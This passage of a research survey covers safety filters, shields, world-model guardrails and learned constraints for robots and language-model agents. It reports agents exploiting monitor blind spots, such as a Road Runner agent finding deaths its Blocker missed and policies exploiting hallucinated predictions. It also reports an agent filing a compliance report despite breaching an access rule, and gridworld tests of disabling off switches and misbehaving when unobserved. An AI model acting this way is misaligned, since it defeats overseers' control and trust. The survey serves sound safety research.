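The researchers used 30 recordings per task, but they calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000. Even then, the estimated probability of staying safe could be off by ten percentage points. The chain also describes one agent's behavior, so a more capable replacement would need new recordings.

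### The arithmetic of rare disasters

An error of ten percentage points may be tolerable for an unattended stove in a simulation, but some harms must almost never happen. If an action causes a disaster with probability p, the chance of seeing no disaster in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 1%.

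If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded harm does not show that a treatment is harmless.

Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, that is nearly six years. Running many copies of the agent at once would save time, but each trial would still risk a disaster. If the true risk is one in a million, three million trials will cause three disasters on average, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Even if the system is ten times safer, the chance of a disaster during the test is about 26%. A single failure would raise the number of trials required to about 4.7 million.

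In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded that measuring such software's reliability statistically would take an impractical amount of testing.

A model can reduce the amount of data needed by breaking a disaster into steps. Suppose a tank bursts only if a valve sticks, an alarm fails and a drain blocks, each with a probability of 1%. If the three failures are independent, the risk of a burst is one in a million. Engineers could test each part 10,000 times, find that its failure rate is at most about 1.2%, and conclude that the risk of a burst is below two in a million, all without bursting a tank. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that nothing else can burst the tank. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption behind fault-tolerant software,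 which relies on several separately written versions of a program. They found statistical methods infeasible for this kind of software too.

A shield that learns the whole environment can need far more data than a test of one action. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds once the agent has tried every action in every state a certain number of times. That number grows in proportion to the number of states and to the square of H/ε, where H is how many steps ahead the shield must look and ε is the error in risk that the designers can accept. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore makes the number a hundred times larger. This many tries is enough for the proof, but a particular environment may need fewer.

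A simulator can run three million trials without hurting anyone, and it can start them from states that rarely occur in the real world. But the trials measure the simulator's disaster rate, and somebody has to establish that it matches the real rate.

### What people still have to supply

These methods learn how the environment behaves, or how risk builds up in it, but they take the definition of danger from people. For robust shielding, people write this definition in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One formula for the grid with bombs requires that whenever the agent hits a bomb, it reaches a medic within ten steps and is still with one on the next step. People also have to label the states so the formula can refer to "bomb" and "medic".

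Brorholt and colleagues start from a list of safe states, and ProSh starts from a cost function. Wang and colleagues assume that experts in the field will define what is unsafe, and Ascari and colleagues assume that their handwritten rules are correct. More data can correct a wrong estimate of the slip rate, but it will not add a missing label. A shield with a perfect model of the bank's systems would still let the predictable encryption keys through, because nobody had labelled them as a danger.

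People also choose which features of the world the shield's model includes. The Pacman map has 28 open squares, so the coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways. The designers left the coins out because they do not affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, which reduced the model to 4,624 states. But a feature that seems irrelevant can turn out to matter, as the pressure in the water tank's pipe did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical bounds do not cover errors caused by leaving out a relevant feature.

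Even with such simplifications, the environments tested are small. The largest shield in the robust shielding experiments covered 4,950 states, and the adaptive shields were tested on environments of 202 to 2,000 states. Wang and colleagues timed their monitor on models of up to 32 states. By comparison, a four-letter box on a web form can hold 456,976 different entries, and an agent that browses the web receives whole pages of text and images.

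Goodall and Belardinelli also tried their method on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must rescue divers without running out of oxygen. They replaced the table of probabilities with a neural network that uses the images on the screen to predict what will happen next. Their guarantees hold here only if those predictions are accurate enough.

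## Can a learned world model predict harm before an agent acts?

The network that Goodall and Belardinelli used for the Atari game is a *world model*, a learned predictor of what will follow from an action. Roboticists have built whole safety filters on such models. People label pictures of danger for these filters instead of defining it. This suits harms such as a spill, which is easy to see but hard to express in terms of positions and speeds.

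### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. A conventional filter would need a model of how the arm, the soft bag, the Skittles and the table interact, and a formula that defines a spill. The team replaced both with learned components.

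They recorded 1,300 short runs. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag cleanly, and in 150 it spilled sweets. Their world model consists of an *encoder* and a transition model. The encoder, an existing vision network, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, z. The transition model, trained on the recordings, predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's actions. They then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a *failure classifier*, ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

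The classifier detects only spills that have already happened. To find the states from which a spill is unavoidable, the system learns a value V that satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }.

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a, and E is the average over its predictions. The value of a state is the lower of its current safety and its future safety if the robot takes the best action. Suppose the bag is still upright, with ℓ(z) = 0.8, but the arm has yanked it so hard that even the best action leads to a value of −0.5. Then V(z) is −0.5, and the filter treats failure as unavoidable. The states with negative V are the learned counterpart of the backward reachable tube.

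In one of the team's simpler experiments, the latent state had 544 numbers, but exact methods can handle only about six. The team therefore trained a neural network to approximate V by trial and error in futures simulated by the world model, without more real spills. The training version of the equation gives later steps slightly less weight so that the calculation settles on a single answer. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted value. If a proposed action would take V below a small threshold, the filter switches to this policy.

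Park and Tu's version of V assumed the worst disturbance, whereas this one averages over the model's predictions. If most of the predicted futures are safe, a rare disaster can barely change the average. Nakamura and colleagues note that designers could make the filter more conservative by using the worst of several predictions instead.

### Skittles and M&Ms

The team first tried the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A filter that saw only images and the car's heading classified states almost as well as one that knew the car's true position. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the image-based filter scored 0.984 and the other scored 0.987.

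In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Without a filter, it toppled at least one in 36% of 50 trials. The latent filter cut this to 20% and raised the share of safe, completed lifts from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the fall only at step 28.

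For the real arm, the team deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those it dropped a single Skittle. The improvement is large, but with only 15 runs, the filtered spill rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

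The same filter worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, none of which appeared in the training data. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and contain sweets of a different weight. The team suspects that the encoder correctly encoded them as bags of sweets, but the transition model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

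Nakamura and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. The world model, the classifier and the learned value can each be wrong. The filter also protects only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some examples of failure. These are easy to collect when the task involves sweets, but nobody can collect 150 recordings of a disaster that must never happen.

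### Futures that the model invents

A world model produces a definite-looking prediction whether or not it has seen anything similar, whereas a shield with little data can at least have wide intervals. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call an output a *hallucination* if it looks plausible but has lost its connection to reality. They point out that later stages amplify errors from the encoder. *MEND* (2026) finds that such errors compound as the model predicts further ahead.

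The worst hallucinations for a safety filter are false predictions that the agent will escape danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to simulate driving into that region, it predicted that the car would enter and then teleport to a safe spot. A filter that learns from this prediction will rate the drive as safe.

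Training makes such errors more harmful because the fallback policy learns to choose whichever action has the best imagined outcome. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that the policy can exploit hallucinated transitions in this way. This adds to the earlier worry that a skilled agent would find the mistakes in its shield, because training the filter also amounts to a search for them.

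In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of why invented futures look so ordinary. They studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated movement tasks. When they started it from an unfamiliar state, its imagined future tended to drift back towards situations common in training. Models that predict positions and speeds directly usually become unstable when they are wrong, which is easier to notice. Berger and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as an observation rather than a definitive finding, because it rests on comparing the paths by eye.

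Seo and colleagues make their filter treat ignorance as danger. They train several predictors on the same data from different random starting points. The predictors tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. If u is the amount of disagreement and ε the most the designers will tolerate, the filter replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. Too much disagreement makes the second term negative, so the state counts as a failure even if the classifier sees nothing wrong. Like the interval-based shields, this filter assumes the worst where its data are thin.

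The team chose ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. They measured the disagreement on familiar runs kept out of training and set ε high enough that the disagreement stayed below it on most of those runs. This guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but not on how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, because the designers have no examples of those dangers to calibrate on.

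The team tested the filter on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The robot failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. But the uncertainty-aware filter left 8% of attempts unfinished and overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 1% and 7% for the ordinary filter.

### When the predictors agree on a mistake

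Disagreement among predictors is a useful warning only if they disagree when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors had all learned from the same ordinary driving, so they kept agreeing even when they were wrong, and the uncertainty-aware filter let the car crash.

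Berger and colleagues describe a related problem in which the predictors agree more as an imagined future drifts towards familiar states, even though their predictions are moving further from the real environment. A filter that relies on disagreement could therefore become more confident as its predictions get worse.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. After each step, their filter compares the latent state it predicted, ẑ, with the state the encoder infers from the new camera image, z. The distance between them is the latest prediction error. From the recent errors, the filter sets a radius q and then uses the lowest value within that distance of its next prediction:

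V̄ = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

The error radius q grows when the world model's predictions have been poor, making the filter intervene earlier, but stays small when they have been accurate, so that the filter behaves almost as before. An adaptive form of conformal prediction adjusts q. Whenever an error exceeds q, the method aims to keep a higher share of errors within the radius at the next step. An upper limit on q keeps the filter from reacting to latent states that correspond to nothing real. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

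They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many misses. When they fed the world model out-of-date camera images, the best rival filter prevented half as many misses as theirs. The old images looked normal, so the disagreement between predictors barely rose.

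The uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures in one set of simulations with altered conditions, but it often classed the robot's situation as unfamiliar and overrode its actions until the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had more failures in those simulations but completed the most tasks.

The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not the chance of harm. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts changing what the robot does. The method learns from errors it has already observed. This can work when a car enters a slippery zone some distance from an obstacle, because the filter has time to react. If the first wrong prediction concerns the step that causes the disaster, the filter measures the error too late to prevent it.

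### What the compressed state leaves out

An encoder has to discard most of the information in an image, and it may discard what safety depends on. That information may also be missing from the image itself. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with a thermal camera, but failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials with an ordinary camera.

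Overall accuracy would have hidden this weakness. A classifier using the ordinary camera's latent state classified 87% of images correctly, mostly because the wax was usually safe. When the team gave safe and overheated wax equal weight, the score fell to 63%, while guessing would score 50%.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though the robot had no thermal camera. But it acted earlier and at more variable temperatures, because it had learned that lifting the pan helps but still could not measure the wax's temperature. Training it also required someone to realise that temperature mattered and to have a thermal camera.

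Cao and Bansal's error check might not reveal such a gap, because it compares two latent states. If neither state contains the temperature, they can match perfectly while the wax overheats.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it began but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues made the filter more cautious by calibrating its threshold on known spills, aiming to let through about 12% of them. In the test, full bottles spilled in 14% of trials, whether the filter had only a camera or touch sensors as well. But because the camera-only filter could not tell whether a bottle was full, calibration made it block most harmless movements too. It allowed only 18% of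 the harmless movements with an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how conservative a filter must be when it relies on a latent state. They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken in similar latent states. Suppose one cell holds 40 safe actions and 2 dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the 2 dangerous actions only by refusing the 40 safe ones as well. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that fall into such mixed cells. It is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while still stopping every recorded dangerous action.

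Researchers tested this with a ball that rolls through a maze containing a block that changes position from run to run. One filter used the world model's latent state, which the planner also used to choose actions. The other used a separate encoder that learned only from the safety labels. The researchers calibrated both filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| | World model's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
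|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The planner with no filter also reached 72% of the goals, though 37% of its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the cells, but the separate encoder had less overlap at all three settings they tried. A third design, which used the safety labels to train the world model itself, helped little. All these results come from one simulated maze.

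The world model's latent state retained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter gave both scenes in every pair the same verdict. It still met its target miss rate of 2%, because most dangerous actions involved walls, and it could detect those. A calibrated miss rate is an average over the kinds of danger in the calibration data, so a filter can meet its target while missing a large share of one kind.

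The separate encoder did better because it learned from the labels which information to keep. Nothing in its training rewards it for keeping information about a danger that nobody labelled, such as the bank's predictable encryption keys.

Users can specify some dangers after the filter has been trained. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a filter that accepts a picture of an unwanted outcome while the robot is in use and keeps the robot away from similar states. A user might forbid sweeping objects into one part of a table and later allow it. The filter doesn't need retraining for each new constraint, but the user still has to recognise the harm and have a picture of it. Other methods infer constraints from demonstrations instead of labels or pictures.

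### Forecasts for language-model agents

A *predictive guardrail* applies the same idea to language-model agents. Before an agent acts, a language model serves as the world model and forecasts the consequences in words. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The world model received the proposed action, the situation so far and the written safety rules. It returned a risk verdict, the relevant rules and an explanation.

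The team compared agents without forecasts to agents with advisory or enforced forecasts. In the advisory version, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the enforced version, the guardrail checked each eligible action and blocked those it rated too risky, and the agent had to propose something else. The table gives the results for digital workflows as pairs of scores from 0 to 100. The first score is safety adherence, which falls when an agent breaks limits on tools, resources or the flow of information, and the second is task completion.

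| Agent's model | No forecast | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Enforcement raised adherence for all four models. Advice had mixed effects, and some of the differences may be noise, since Qwen's scores without forecasts ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of results. Qwen's drop with advice is probably real, because its score also fell by about five or six points when other models made the forecasts.

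Advice did little partly because agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital workflows and in no more than 16% of household tasks. In digital workflows, they usually changed their action after a consultation, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents also treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their plans. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

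In digital workflows, enforcement used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as running without forecasts. In household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many and did not consistently improve safety. The share of household tasks that an agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately, using recorded runs and seven prediction models. The models predicted the risk of the current action and of later ones, up to the sixth action in digital workflows and the third in household tasks. Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the first, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.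 Missing later risks is a serious weakness because the main reason to predict consequences is to catch harm that appears only several steps later.

A guardrail can also fail when the agent cannot follow its advice. In one household task, an agent wanted to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The simulator did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

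### Why a corrupted forecast can still help

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by corrupting it. Four of their five alterations damaged or removed the explanation but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. With Qwen, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised safety adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. This suggests that Qwen could stay within the rules without the explanation but needed it to find another way to finish the task. It does not show that prediction was useless, because the guardrail still had its original verdict. With Gemini, however, three of these four alterations lowered both adherence and completion.

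The fifth alteration also reversed the verdict, so the guardrail blocked the actions it would have allowed and allowed the rest. Qwen's adherence rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell sharply to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for adherence and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are presumably harmless, so a reversed guardrail blocks nearly all actions, and the agent breaks few rules because it does almost nothing.

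A guardrail can therefore improve a safety score in at least two ways, by identifying dangerous actions or by simply making the agent do less. Doing less is no protection where refusal itself causes harm, as in Pandya and colleagues' driving example. The ordinary enforced guardrail probably identified some dangerous actions, because Qwen's adherence rose by eight points while its completion fell by only one. The size of each effect is unclear. A comparison with a guardrail that blocked actions at random equally often would have helped to separate them, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one.

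They replaced the forecasts with evidence from a trial run of each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini, which suggests that poor forecasts had limited its guardrail. For Qwen and GLM, adherence stayed within a point of the score with ordinary forecasts. Even accurate information about the next step did not eliminate violations over the whole task.

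## Can a definition of danger be learned from human behaviour and feedback?

Better predictions do not help a filter that has the wrong definition of danger. The failure classifiers in latent safety filters learn part of their definition from images that people have labelled. Other methods learn a cost function from how careful people behave, from people's judgements of an agent's runs, or from a warning, without further detail, that some action was dangerous.

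### What careful people avoid

Most drivers keep their distance from the car ahead even when driving closer would save time, though few could say exactly when following becomes tailgating. *Inverse constraint learning* is meant to infer such unwritten rules from recordings of an expert and a reward function for the task. It looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert passed up.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) treats learning a constraint from an expert's behaviour as a game between two players. Suppose the expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The policy player looks for the fastest route the current constraint allows. At first there is no constraint, so it drives straight through the trees. The constraint player then picks the constraint that penalises this route most heavily compared with the expert's.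 In practice, it trains a classifier to tell the states on the two routes apart. The policy player plans again under the new constraint, and the two keep taking turns.

Behaviour alone can be ambiguous because several combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, as Jang, Song and Park (2023) point out in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. A waiter who carries a tray slowly may be keeping it level or just be in no hurry. Their method attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task and treats the rest as a constraint. In simulations with new objects and positions, its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. But people still had to choose which features of the situation the task reward could depend on.

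### A constraint that depends on the teacher's brakes

Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the method recovers the backward reachable tube, meaning every state from which the expert could no longer avoid a tree. The learned constraint would then cover more than the trees themselves, which are the failure set.

An expert who never crashes never enters the tube, because a crash would follow. Someone who avoids only the trees therefore behaves exactly like someone who avoids the whole tube, and no set of safe demonstrations can distinguish them. Now let ρ_E(s) be how often the expert visits state s, and ρ_L(s) how often an unconstrained learner does. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

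c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ).

The theorem assumes that the learner visits every state and that the expert visits every state outside the tube. The score is then infinite throughout the tube, where ρ_E is zero, and finite everywhere else.

No real driver visits every safe spot in a forest. Demonstrations of many different journeys cover more of these spots, but a safe clearing that no driver crossed still gets the same score as a tree.

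The team tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. They compared a clumsy car with an agile one, whose speed and steering controls had about twice the range. The agile car's learned constraint looked much like the obstacle itself, while the clumsy car's covered a larger area, similar to the tube the team had computed separately. Earlier studies had often used agile systems, where the tube and the failure set nearly coincide, so the two were easy to confuse.

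The difference matters when the agent and its teacher have different abilities. At 20 m/s, a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, and one who brakes at 10 m/s² needs 20 metres. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall. A constraint learned from the weak braker forbids this state, even though a car with strong brakes could stop with 10 metres to spare. If the constraint is learned from the strong braker instead, it allows the state, and a car with weak brakes would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

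Engineers can avoid the crash if they know how the new car brakes. They treat the learned constraint as a failure set and compute a new tube around it, so the weak braker starts slowing down at 40 metres, as it should. Qadri and colleagues expect this to make a clumsy agent overcautious if its teacher was only moderately agile. It should not do so in their own setting, where the more agile system always has the smaller tube, because any path that keeps the clumsy agent safe indefinitely already stays out of the teacher's tube. Recomputing does not help a strong braker that learns from a weak one, because it must still stay out of the weak braker's tube and therefore start slowing down at 40 metres.

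A learned constraint would therefore hold back an agent that is simply faster or more precise than its human teachers, but would not endanger it. However, an agent that is better than its teachers in some ways is usually worse in others. A human driver might edge into a crowded crossing after catching a pedestrian's eye. For a self-driving car that cannot make eye contact, the same move may be far riskier than it appears in the demonstrations. An agent may also have options that its teacher lacked, such as the email to the waterworks that raised the pressure in the tank's pipe. An operator who could not change the pressure never had to choose not to, so recordings of that operator contain no evidence that changing it is dangerous.

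Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With the two drivers, this leaves the strong braker's 20 metres. An agent with better brakes than any of the systems used for learning would still get a constraint that forbids too many states.

A reward learned from an expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics may give the wrong policy under another, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for a wide class of assumptions about how experts act. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. That result assumes that the expert's choices follow a particular statistical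 model, and it requires an expert who can perform the task under both dynamics.

### When the teacher did not know a better way

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used the theorem to build safety filters. They learned a constraint from demonstrations, used it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trained a filter on those labels. In three simple tasks, the filter allowed collisions in at most 1.8% of runs, about as few as a filter trained on the true labels. With a simulated quadrotor, it allowed collisions in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% for one trained on the true labels. Some of this gap came from a shortcut that saved training time. Without the shortcut, the rate fell to 9.3%.

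These filters need a model of the dynamics. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn both the dynamics and the constraints from safe demonstrations. Their method makes small changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a change would have earned more reward, the method treats the resulting path as forbidden, assuming the expert would otherwise have taken it. They prove that this inference is valid if the expert is perfectly optimal and the reward and the predictions are correct.

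The method was tested on five simulated robots, each with a hidden rule about where it could go or how it could move. Agents trained with the learned constraints broke these rules 35% to 97% less often than agents trained with the main earlier method, which also needed recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. One four-legged robot still broke its rule on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

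The assumption that the expert is optimal is hard to defend when the agent is better than people at its work. A chemist who never uses a certain quick synthesis may know that it releases a toxic gas, or may never have discovered it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so this method would forbid the synthesis in both, and it could block many of the improvements that people wanted from a better agent. Demonstrations can also make a harmful action look safe. If the bank's programmers had used the generator of predictable keys for years, their behaviour would count as evidence that it was safe.

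### Verdicts on whole runs

People can often judge behaviour that they could not demonstrate themselves. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn a cost function from such judgements. An evaluator watches a recording of the agent, which the system divides into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Each state in the segment then receives the same label. If a state appears n₁ times in safe segments and n₂ times in unsafe ones, its estimated chance of being safe is

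p(s) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

and the cost function counts it as unsafe if p is below one half.

Suppose a robot goes through a doorway in 40 runs and later breaks a vase in 30 of them. The doorway gets a p of 10/40, or 0.25, so the cost function wrongly counts it as unsafe. The moment when the vase breaks appears only in unsafe runs, so its p is zero. Chirra and colleagues prove that the errors always overestimate danger, so a policy that respects the limit under the learned cost also respects it under the true cost.

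The proof assumes feedback on every state and an evaluator who never overlooks a danger. Occasional oversights may do little harm. If the evaluator judges each moment separately and misses 30% of broken vases at random, the breakage gets a p of about 0.3 and still counts as unsafe. But if the evaluator can never see vases break in a dark corner, those breakages get a p of 1, however many recordings the evaluator watches. To save time, the system asks only about runs that contain enough unfamiliar states, so it is unlikely to revisit an early mistake.

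In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, agents trained this way came within about 80% of the performance of the best agent given the true cost. But a script with access to the true cost gave all the feedback, so it had none of the errors people make when they get tired or miss something. The driving and obstacle tasks also needed a judgment on each individual state, which would be expensive to get from people.

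The team also reused a cost function learned with one robot to train another with a different body. On a task with a boundary, the second robot broke the limit on 0.18% of steps with the reused cost function and 0.63% with the true one, but it earned less reward with the reused one. The cost function could transfer partly because the team had hidden the first robot's speed and acceleration from it, leaving only information about goals, boundaries and obstacles. Feedback has an advantage over demonstrations for this kind of transfer because an evaluator can mark the collision itself, which is the same for both robots, whereas a demonstration shows only how far away one body had to stay. The advantage disappears if the evaluator marks moments that merely look too close, because that judgement depends on how well the robot can stop.

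### Learning from human interventions

Judging a run after it ends is too late if the agent must not make even one mistake. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block every catastrophic move before it happened. After about four and a half hours, they trained a network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training.

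In Pong, the agent was forbidden to move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and it learned the game without causing a catastrophe. The same Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, the agent was forbidden to shoot its own barriers, and it caused no catastrophes there either.

Road Runner was harder. The agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The researchers counted any death on that level as a catastrophe, and an early Blocker prevented most of them. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then searched the Blocker's 20,000 training frames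 for labelling mistakes. After 20 minutes of corrections and some retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels had made a large difference because the agent could earn more points by finding deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent.

The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the person blocking them did not need to be good at the game. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and a person would have to understand the game well to block that mistake.

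Human time was another obstacle. The time needed is

time per decision × situations watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, the human time needed was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Learning from a safer agent therefore takes more human time, and the rarest catastrophes take the most.

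Newer systems for training robots try to reduce the work people have to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that penalizes the robot when a person steps in, so the person's correction does not have to be good. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control. A person still has to notice whatever the second agent misses, and Anthropic's testers rarely caught what the company's classifier had missed.

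### Rules from a single bit

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reduces the human contribution to one yes-or-no answer per step. In its method, EPO-Safe, a language model plans its actions under a few written rules, which at first only require it to reach the target efficiently. After each step, the model may receive a warning that the action was dangerous, with no explanation. After a few attempts, it looks for patterns in the warnings and rewrites its rules. Its weights never change, so everything it learns is in text that people can read and correct.

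Gallego tested this in five gridworlds, small puzzles in which the visible reward can differ from a hidden score that includes safety. Each agent had three rounds of three attempts. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's median hidden score in the last round. The agent in the fourth column also rewrote its rules after each round, but it received the message "No safety warnings" whatever it had done.

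| Gridworld | Dangerous action | EPO-Safe | Told there were no warnings | Fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off Switch | Disabling a tile that can halt the agent | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile when unobserved | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
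| Whisky and Gold | Taking an item that scrambles later actions | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With EPO-Safe, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five. Some of the rules were quite precise. In Side Effects, the model learned that approaching the box from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. Results in Absent Supervisor were less reliable, with scores from 17 to 41 over three repetitions.

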